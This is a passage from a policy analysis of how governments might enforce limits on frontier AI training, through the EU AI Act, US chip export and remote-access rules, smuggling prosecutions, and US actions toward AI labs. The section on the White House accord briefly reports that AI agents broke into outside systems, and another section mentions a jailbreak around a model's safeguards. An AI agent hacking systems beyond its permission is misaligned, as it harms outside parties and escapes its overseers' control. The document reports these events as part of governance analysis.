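Protecting trade secrets may be the hardest problem. The Implementation Act generally keeps inspectors away from research, pricing and personnel data unless the convention requires access. A chemical plant can usually accept an inspection on these terms, because inspectors can confirm that it is not making sarin without learning how it makes its commercial products. They can set their analytical equipment to report only matches with listed chemicals. At an AI laboratory, the evidence is the research data and training code, which are also the most valuable things the company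 owns. Researchers have proposed tools that would report the size of a training run without revealing the code, but no government has yet relied on one to check a rival's compliance.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, is the nearest thing to an implementing law for AI. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, which partly addresses the problem that better methods allow risky models to be trained with fewer operations.

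The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For these evaluations, it can require access to the model through the developer's interface or to the source code. It can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. American federal law has no equivalent, although some states have passed laws on frontier AI.

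There is little enforcement to judge so far. The Commission's powers are only months old, it must let a developer reply before fining it, and it appears to have announced no fines. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Most leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary code in 2025 that sets out how to meet the Act's requirements. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

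The Act would not be enough to fulfil a pledge to limit training. It obliges developers to manage risks but does not cap the size of a model, and it excludes systems that serve only military or national security purposes. It has leverage over foreign companies because they want to sell in Europe. If a developer in California or Hangzhou trained a very large model and used it only internally, without placing it on the European market, the Commission would have little power to intervene.

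## Chip makers and cloud providers as enforcers

The United States can influence AI companies in more places than the European Union can, because companies that train large models almost anywhere need chips designed by American firms. US rules require chip sellers and data centre operators to investigate their customers, refuse some of them and report on others. The US government wrote these rules to keep computing power from China. But a government that had promised to limit AI training would need similar help from the same companies, since they know who uses large numbers of chips and can cut a customer off.

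### Why officials need the companies

BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that escorts chemical weapons inspectors, also runs US export controls. In 2025 it had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of about $191 million. About 620 people worked on US export controls in 1987, so the staff has probably not grown much, although the two counts may cover different jobs. One BIS officer was responsible for checks across Southeast Asia and Australia.

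Chip makers and cloud providers see much more of AI development than officials do, and officials need to deal with only a few of them. The main ones are Nvidia, TSMC, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the last three of which together sell roughly 60% of the world's cloud computing. A cloud provider can use its billing records to estimate the size of a customer's training run without reading the customer's code or data.

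In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud providers adopt the know-your-customer checks that banks use, finding out who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. Export controls at the time restricted chip exports but did not clearly stop foreign companies from renting the chips. Egan and Heim also noted that a provider can cut off a customer's access at any time, but a chip is hard to recall once sold. In "Governing Through the Cloud" (2024), Heim and seven colleagues went further and suggested that providers secure their systems, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce the rules. They thought providers could start with the information already available to them, but would need new technical methods to verify what a customer had trained.

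### Three years of changing rules

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require American cloud providers to report foreign customers that trained very large models. The department proposed a rule, but President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and the proposal apparently never became final.

Biden's officials had issued a broader measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, a few days before they left office. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with easier terms for close allies. It also controlled the trained parameters of the largest closed models. The warning signs for exporters in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* included renting out computing to help train such a model for a company based in certain countries. American companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

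A narrower rule from the same week survived. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) applies to foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, and to firms that package and test chips. These companies must now presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data centre chips unless they can show otherwise.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have let BIS control rented computing, by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The next day BIS made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The conditions in the Federal Register included capping sales at 50% of the volume sold in the United States and requiring the Chinese buyer to screen remote users of the chips. IST's *A Changing Export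 Control Landscape* (2026) described the two moves as mixed signals.

### The remote access rule

BIS released its replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule on 16 November 2026, and the new rule took effect three days later. BIS (2026) described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an odd thing for an agency to say about its own regulation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) read this description as a sign that officials had disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

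The main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, applies to data centres outside the United States that serve companies from Macau or from 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives or will give such companies access to more than 12 million TPP. BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

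Total processing performance (TPP) is the US export rules' measure of a chip's power. It is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers used. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H200. A data centre therefore crosses the threshold when it provides 758 of either chip to covered companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). With the newer B300, 223 chips are enough.

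Suppose a Malaysian company orders 2,000 H200s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm. Those 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of 15.8 million, so the seller needs a licence. If the Malaysian company planned to rent out only 500, section 744.24 would not apply. But if it later raised the number to 1,000, it would need a licence itself, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer even when the chips don't move. BIS also adds up the capacity of data centres that share work over a network, and it counts computing that a customer from a permitted country uses to train models for a Chinese company.

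Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" in the export regulations includes awareness of a high probability. Under the new rule, a seller must also obtain details of the data centre's own customer checks, including whether people or companies from the covered countries directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. A seller therefore gains nothing by not asking. Japan's trade ministry had no such rule in 1981, when its officials accepted what C. Itoh wrote on its forms.

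The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that these countries had a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Diversion means passing controlled goods to a buyer or use that the licence did not allow. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter sends BIS a monthly report listing the parties, the number of chips and their TPP. This exemption does not cover section 744.24, so an American cloud company's data centre in Singapore still needs a licence to serve large Chinese customers.

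BIS also wants help from foreign governments. It has warned that it will look for governments that tolerate evasion. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists import restrictions and tighter chip licensing among the possible consequences. This demand on governments resembles their duty of due diligence under international law, except that Washington sets the standard and decides the penalty.

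### How much training the threshold allows

Dividing 12 million TPP by 16 gives 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 90 days of computing then comes to:

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A run of 10²⁶ operations is about 43 times larger than that, so a developer using only these chips would need more than ten years to finish one. The table applies the same assumptions to other limits.

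| Limit | Total TPP | H100 chips | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access rule | 12 million | 758 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| AI Diffusion Rule, yearly allowance per customer without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 5.2 × 10²⁴ |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 51 million | 3,250 | 10²⁵ |
| A very large run | 514 million | 32,500 | 10²⁶ |

The figures are rough, and a developer that trained with 8-bit numbers could get nearly twice as many operations from the same chips. Still, the American threshold is far below what a frontier model needs. A low threshold suits an embargo, which aims to deny a rival any useful computing, including the experiments that precede a large run. But it is also hard to police from outside, because a cluster of 758 H100s draws only a little over one megawatt, and in 2025 BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts.

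### Existing customers and disputed authority

Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may face future export restrictions. They must hold the licence by then, not just have applied, so they depend on how fast BIS processes applications. As recently as 31 May, BIS had confirmed that its chip controls covered Chinese-owned companies worldwide but said that legitimate data centre operators could keep using their chips until further notice, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

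Some of these arrangements may already be illegal, in BIS's view. It now says that exporters have needed a licence since 2023 if a Chinese company would use more than half of a data centre's computing, even remotely. It has invited companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past deployments contestable. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company that relied on this advice could reasonably argue that the government had changed its position.

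BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that industry groups and foreign governments were wary of such a broad power over an international service, and the bill has not become law. BIS then issued the rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. WilmerHale thinks it is unclear whether that act supports every part of the rule. BIS's case is strongest when a company ships chips to a data centre, which is plainly an export, and weaker when a foreign company rents out chips it already owns.

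The 2018 act exempts export rules from the usual requirement to consult the public first and from much of ordinary court review. Companies may therefore find it hard to challenge a rule before BIS penalises them. The exemptions also let a president withdraw a rule as quickly as he issued it. BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, for example, four months after publishing it. China therefore has a further reason to ask for a statute if the United States offers such rules as part of an agreement.

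### What delegated enforcement has achieved

Nobody knows how many AI chips reach China illegally. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they could complete four simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each in 90 days. The wide range shows how little can be learned from sellers' records once a chip has left its first buyer.

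Prosecutions have increased. By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations into smuggling chips worth billions of dollars, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In a case announced in December 2025, prosecutors in Texas described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. The administration also claimed that financial penalties for export violations had risen 18-fold compared with the Biden years. A few large settlements can produce such a rise, so it does not prove that smuggling has become riskier for the average buyer.

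Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, was Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos oficializa la investigación contra Megaspeed* (2026). The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring found signs of diversion. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments do not usually discuss open cases, but they published this chronology on 17 November 2026, saying that inaccurate information was circulating (Department of Justice, 2026). They announced no charges, and the suspected diversion remains unproven.

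Nvidia acted quickly after the request for records, but the government says its officials had noticed the problem first. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings. Part of the difficulty may be legal, because if Megaspeed kept its chips outside China and only rented them to Chinese companies, the case could depend on BIS's disputed reading of the 2023 rule.

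TSMC's case may have involved more computing power than a year of smuggling. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an AI processor made by the Chinese company Huawei and found a TSMC chip inside. US rules had barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei since 2020. The order appears to have come through another Chinese company, the chip designer Sophgo, which denied any business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the US government. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, and quoted Heim's estimate that TSMC had made almost three million chips matching the design. Even if each had only a third of an H100's power, together they would equal about a million H100s, seven times the middle estimate for chips smuggled in 2024.

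Cadence, an American company that sells software for designing chips, pleaded guilty in July 2025 and agreed to pay more than $140 million. Between 2015 and 2021 it had sold about $45 million of products to a front for China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on a US blacklist. Some employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew who the real customer was, which is what a know-your-customer check is meant to find out, but they did not stop the sales.

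These cases, like those of Kongsberg and Salzgitter, are known because supervision failed, but they suggest that checks on customers work poorly unless someone else looks for violations.

### Paid by the customers they check

A chip maker that refuses a customer loses the sale, and a competitor may take it. Companies make different choices when the law lets them decide whether to sell. OpenAI and Google have supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to a Financial Times report cited in the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026). Those sales were legal, but they show how a company's own policy can decide what its government considers a national security question.

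Penalties can deter forbidden sales. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if p × F > G, where p is its chance of being caught, F is the penalty and G is the profit from the forbidden sale. Cadence paid about three times the value of its forbidden sales. If a chip maker keeps 70% of the price as profit, a penalty of that size deters it only if it expects to be caught more than about 23% of the time. For a penalty of twice the value of the sale, which is normally the most BIS can impose without a criminal case, the figure is 35%. Managers also fear prison, and a ban on exporting would hurt a company far more than a fine. But American AI companies depend on Nvidia and TSMC, so the US government would hesitate to cripple either one. In 1987, Toshiba's American customers lobbied on its behalf because they depended on its products.

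The US government also has a financial interest. Trump announced in December 2025 that the United States would take 25% of the revenue from H200 sales to China. According to the Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*, the New York Times reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had tried to weaken the limits on chip sales. It also reported that the future operator of a Malaysian data centre, which expects to serve a Chinese technology company, is a client of the financial firm Lutnick used to lead. These claims are not official findings, but they would still matter to a foreign government deciding whether to rely on the Commerce Department's supervision.

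Reporting duties help because officials can compare one company's account with another's. Under the new rule, a server maker's monthly report on chips sent to Malaysia should match what the data centre tells its suppliers. Independent auditors could compare both with electricity bills and the chips' serial numbers. Such checks can still fail. Banks have faced know-your-customer laws and regular examinations for decades, yet TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 to failures that had let criminals launder money, and paid about $3 billion.

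A location check relies less on the seller's honesty. In a method described by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne in 2024, a trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds or less, the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because ordinary network delays could explain it. Nvidia has developed optional software that reports where its chips are, and the proposed Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for exported chips.

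Location checks would help most against smuggling but would not prevent remote access, because a chip in Malaysia gives the same reply whether a local bank or a Chinese laboratory is renting it. Chinese buyers may also distrust a chip that sends replies to an American server, and Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible tracking functions in July 2025.

### Clouds and foundries outside Washington's reach

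American rules reach TSMC because it uses American technology. They have little effect on SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes chips for Huawei, beyond limiting the equipment it can buy. Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei run large clouds inside China and do not report their customers to Washington. The US government claims some authority over Chinese chips abroad. In 2025 it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend processors could break American rules (discussed in Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*), but it could hardly enforce that warning inside China.

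If China pledged to limit AI training, its government would need its own cloud providers and foundries to check compliance. US officials can partly see what Chinese companies do on rented American chips in Malaysia, but they will learn less as those companies move to Chinese chips at home, a move that strict controls encourage. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* similarly argues that cloud companies in Southeast Asia might choose Huawei's chips if that let them keep Chinese customers. However, China still makes far fewer advanced chips than Nvidia sells, so the United States will probably keep some of its leverage for several years.

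### From an embargo to an agreement

Nobody expected the Soviet Union to help enforce CoCom's rules, which were meant to weaken it. An AI agreement, however, would need the cooperation of China, which American chip rules are meant to hold back.

Some of the tools used to enforce export controls would also be useful for enforcing a cap on training at home. The United States now has a standard unit for counting computing power, a way to add it up across linked data centres, and companies that are learning to trace who owns their customers. If Washington agreed to a cap, it could require the same records from domestic data centres. It would need new rules to do so, because section 744.24 does not cover chips that have not been exported, such as those OpenAI uses to train models in Texas.

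The rule also depends mainly on the customer's nationality, while a cap would depend on the size of a training run, whoever ordered it. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule was closer to a cap because its warning for cloud providers concerned the training of very large models, although it too applied only to customers from certain countries.

Cloud providers would be unreliable monitors of some of the most important developers. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so there is no separate provider to report an oversized training run. Amazon and Microsoft own stakes in developers that rent from them. Inspectors or tamper-resistant records would have to cover these cases, as well as training outside large data centres.

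Washington could also offer chips in return for compliance. Supporters of strict controls object to any bargaining over the controls. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* argues that governments traditionally adjusted export controls in response to security risks, not to gain leverage in negotiations. But in September 2025 BIS extended many of its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, then weeks later suspended the change for a year from 10 November as part of a trade truce with China. The reversal shows Beijing that American controls are negotiable, but also that it could lose access again in the next trade dispute.

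The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on trade with non-members is a steadier model. An AI agreement could promise chips to any country that accepted limits and inspections, and specify which breaches would end the supply. China might want that promise less as its own chip industry grows. China would also be unlikely to accept reports from American companies as the only proof that it was complying, just as the United States would not trust Alibaba to report what runs in Alibaba's data centres.

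## The United States and its frontier laboratories

American chip rules mostly govern what companies send abroad. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied the same export law to AI models, and two of the most capable American models went offline within hours. This is the clearest evidence so far of what the US government can make a frontier developer do. But the episode concerned who could use finished models, whereas enforcing a pledge to cap training would require controlling a company before its model existed.

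### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's Mythos 5 can find unknown security flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. Fable 5 is a version for the general public, with safeguards meant to block dangerous uses. On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement also covered foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic in the United States.

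Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones at short notice, so it shut both models off for everyone. Although Anthropic complied, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak" (a way around a model's safeguards) and that other public models could find the same software flaws.

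Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). He would not confirm or deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the safeguards. Other departments had not reviewed the decision beforehand, and Kessler said a letter of this kind did not require such a review.

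On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he lifted the remaining controls on both models. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

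The 18-day restriction had led to a promise about models that did not yet exist. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about the process. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### Whether this power reaches training

Lutnick's letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act on emerging technologies and a rule that lets BIS require a licence when goods might reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown found weaknesses in this reasoning. Commerce had never before treated a model as controlled technology, or access to a model over the internet as an export. Treating access as an export also conflicted with BIS's earlier advice to companies. The military intelligence rule is tied to particular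 countries, including China and Russia, yet the letter also applied to Canadians and Britons.

Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had completed the consultation and public notice that the act requires before it controls an emerging technology. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether the department had judged other companies' models by the same standard. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, but the government revoked it on 30 June, which may have left the court with little to decide.

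Anthropic obeyed without testing these arguments. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had just filed for a stock market listing. A quarrel with the government could have frightened investors. A company ordered to abandon a training run worth billions of dollars would have more reason to go to court, where a weak legal basis for the order would matter.

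A limit on training would need a different legal basis, because export law does not reach a company that trains a model in the United States with American staff and keeps it in-house. The directive did not stop Anthropic's American employees from using Mythos 5 or training its successor. Its rule on foreign employees, which covered Mythos 5 for two weeks, came closest to affecting development. American laboratories employ many foreign researchers, so a longer ban could seriously slow a project, but their American colleagues could still finish it.

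China would gain little from this power even if the courts upheld it. The American armed forces could still use a model restricted to Americans, which is what a Chinese negotiator would most want to prevent.

### Voluntary review before release

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which took a much gentler approach. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

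The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing them. Lutnick relied on a separate statute, so his directive did not legally contradict the order. But a developer who read the order on 2 June could not have expected the letter of 12 June.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office that tests models, has also made voluntary agreements with developers to evaluate national security risks, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. These arrangements give officials technical knowledge they would need under any AI agreement, but not early warning of an oversized training run, because a developer can wait until the model is nearly ready for release before contacting the government.

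### The White House accord

After a summer in which AI agents broke into outside systems, Trump invited technology executives to lunch on 29 September and signed a one-page accord with six of them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the idea for the accord and circulated the draft, according to Semafor and Politico reports summarised in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), so the companies largely wrote their own promises.

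Each company agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes in full:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and ensure that it does not hack into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment
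- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists the signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD attended the lunch but did not sign. The accord therefore covers the best-known American laboratories but not the two largest cloud providers, which also develop their own models.

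The accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December officials and the six companies met again and set some dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026):

| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls, and "aim" to have the board committee review compliance |

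An auditor hired at the end of December would have a month to examine a company before its board met, which is enough time to read policies but hardly enough to test them. The auditor reports to that board, and the accord would not oblige anyone to tell the government if the auditor found a serious problem.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (Baker Botts, 2026) noted that it has no formal enforcement mechanism, so a company that misses the January date faces embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. The government might also issue another export directive, and that unspoken threat may do more to make the companies comply than the accord itself.

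A company could also meet all the conditions of the accord and still train a model of any size, because the accord's only provision on training is that companies will monitor it. The auditors will learn how to examine a laboratory from inside, and a future agreement with China could use them if a law required them to report to the government as well.

### Older laws that might stop a training run

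The Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence and require companies to put defence orders ahead of other customers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the act's power to collect information from industry when it required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Trump later revoked the order, but a president could issue a similar one without asking Congress, as long as Congress keeps renewing the act.

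Stopping a run under the act would be harder. Presidents have mostly used it to get companies to make more of something, such as ventilators in 2020. A government lawyer could argue that the power to allocate facilities includes the power to keep a data centre from training a particular model. The developer would answer that Congress wrote the act to build up production for defence, not to forbid it. No court has ruled on this, so a president who relied on the government's argument in a negotiation might be unable to keep his promise.

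Emergency powers have a similar gap. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions after he declares an emergency over a foreign threat, but only if they involve some foreign interest. He could probably stop a Gulf investor from paying for a data centre, but he could block much less of what an American company does when it trains models on its own chips with its own money.

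Presidents have no general power to take over a private business in an emergency. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court held in Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer that he had acted without authority from Congress or the Constitution, and he gave the mills back. The justices might be more lenient if a president were carrying out a treaty the Senate had approved, but Medellín v. Texas suggests he would still want a statute.

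The government is also a large customer. Kahn reported that in February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic had wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using its models on government work. Anthropic challenged the designation in federal court.

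Anthropic gave up the government's business rather than accept the terms. The loss did not deter investors, and by June a funding round had valued the company at $965 billion. The government could likewise enforce a training cap by refusing to buy from any company that exceeded it, but a company that expected a large commercial lead might accept the loss. Some observers saw the June directive as a second attempt to punish Anthropic. If foreign governments think Washington uses its powers against companies it dislikes, they will wonder whether it would use them against a company it favours.

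Presidents can also pressure companies in private. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November during a personal scandal, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied its directors. Few chief executives would lightly ignore such a president's request to stop a training run. But Trump used his influence to help the head of a company that his own officials regulate, so a rival state could not count on him to use it against such a company.

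The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. The law firm Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. The accord may have given the FTC more grounds for action, since a company that publicly promises an outside audit and does not arrange one could be deceiving its customers. For a first offence of this kind, however, the FTC usually obtains an order against repeating the conduct and can seek fines only if the company breaks that order. The FTC also acts after the event, and it could not treat a training run as deceptive if the company had described it accurately.

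Under the law as of December 2026, Trump could promise with some confidence to keep a specific model away from foreign users. He could also promise that officials would see the leading models before release, but only for as long as the companies agreed. He could not promise to keep American companies from training models above a fixed size.

### State laws and the effort to override them

The strictest American rules for frontier developers come from the states. California's law, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires faster reporting. Illinois goes further by requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's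 *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and in October California passed new laws on how to validate AI auditors.

These laws show that American governments can put binding duties on the companies that signed the voluntary accord, though none of them caps the size of a model. Their value to a national pledge is limited, because a governor has no duty to enforce a state law in the way the president promised Beijing, and a state could repeal its law without asking the president.

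The Trump administration has spent a year trying to weaken state AI rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) traces the campaign to July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

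The administration also intervened while a state was still considering a bill. In February 2026 the White House told a Republican leader in Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but later died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

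In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some conflicting state laws. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that only Congress can override state law this way (*EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). He is probably right about executive orders, which bind federal agencies and not state legislatures. But pressure can work without a court victory. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department.

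The administration reasonably argues that fifty sets of rules would burden developers, and a single federal law would also be easier for a foreign government to understand and rely on. But the White House has tried to remove the duties that states impose before Congress has agreed on federal ones to replace them. If it succeeded, American companies would have fewer binding obligations than they do now.

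### Bills after the midterm elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. More than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to an exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several bills that would give the federal government power over the development of models:

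| Bill | Power over development | Use for a training cap |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presents "an imminent catastrophic risk" | Only if a particular run looked dangerous |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced AI development would pause until a new federal agency exists | Goes further than a cap |
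| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | No models that can design better models until federal safeguards are in place | Limits what a model can do, not how large it is |
| AI Kill Switch Act (planned) | Developers must be able to shut their systems down, and the Homeland Security Secretary could order it after certain catastrophes | Little, because it acts after the harm |

The FRONTIER Act has the best prospects because members of both parties have sponsored it. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, based on a longer draft they had published in June. It would require developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to have safety plans, report incidents and undergo outside reviews. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under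 federal control. Trahan has since proposed letting stronger state laws survive, but Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the end of November.

The bill's emergency power is the only one with broad support that would apply directly to training, but it is poorly suited to enforcing an international cap. A run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations would break a limit of 10²⁶ even if the model turned out to be harmless. To stop the run, the Commerce Secretary would have to show a judge that the model threatened an imminent catastrophe, and might fail. Congress could avoid this by letting the Secretary stop any run that breaks an agreement in force.

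Penalties would also need to be large enough to deter violations. The June draft set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). If Congress used the same figure for a cap, a single violation lasting 100 days would bring a fine of up to $100 million. Renting 29,000 chips for that time at $2 per chip per hour costs about $140 million, so the fine would be less than the cost of the run itself, and a company that expected to earn billions from the model would pay it.

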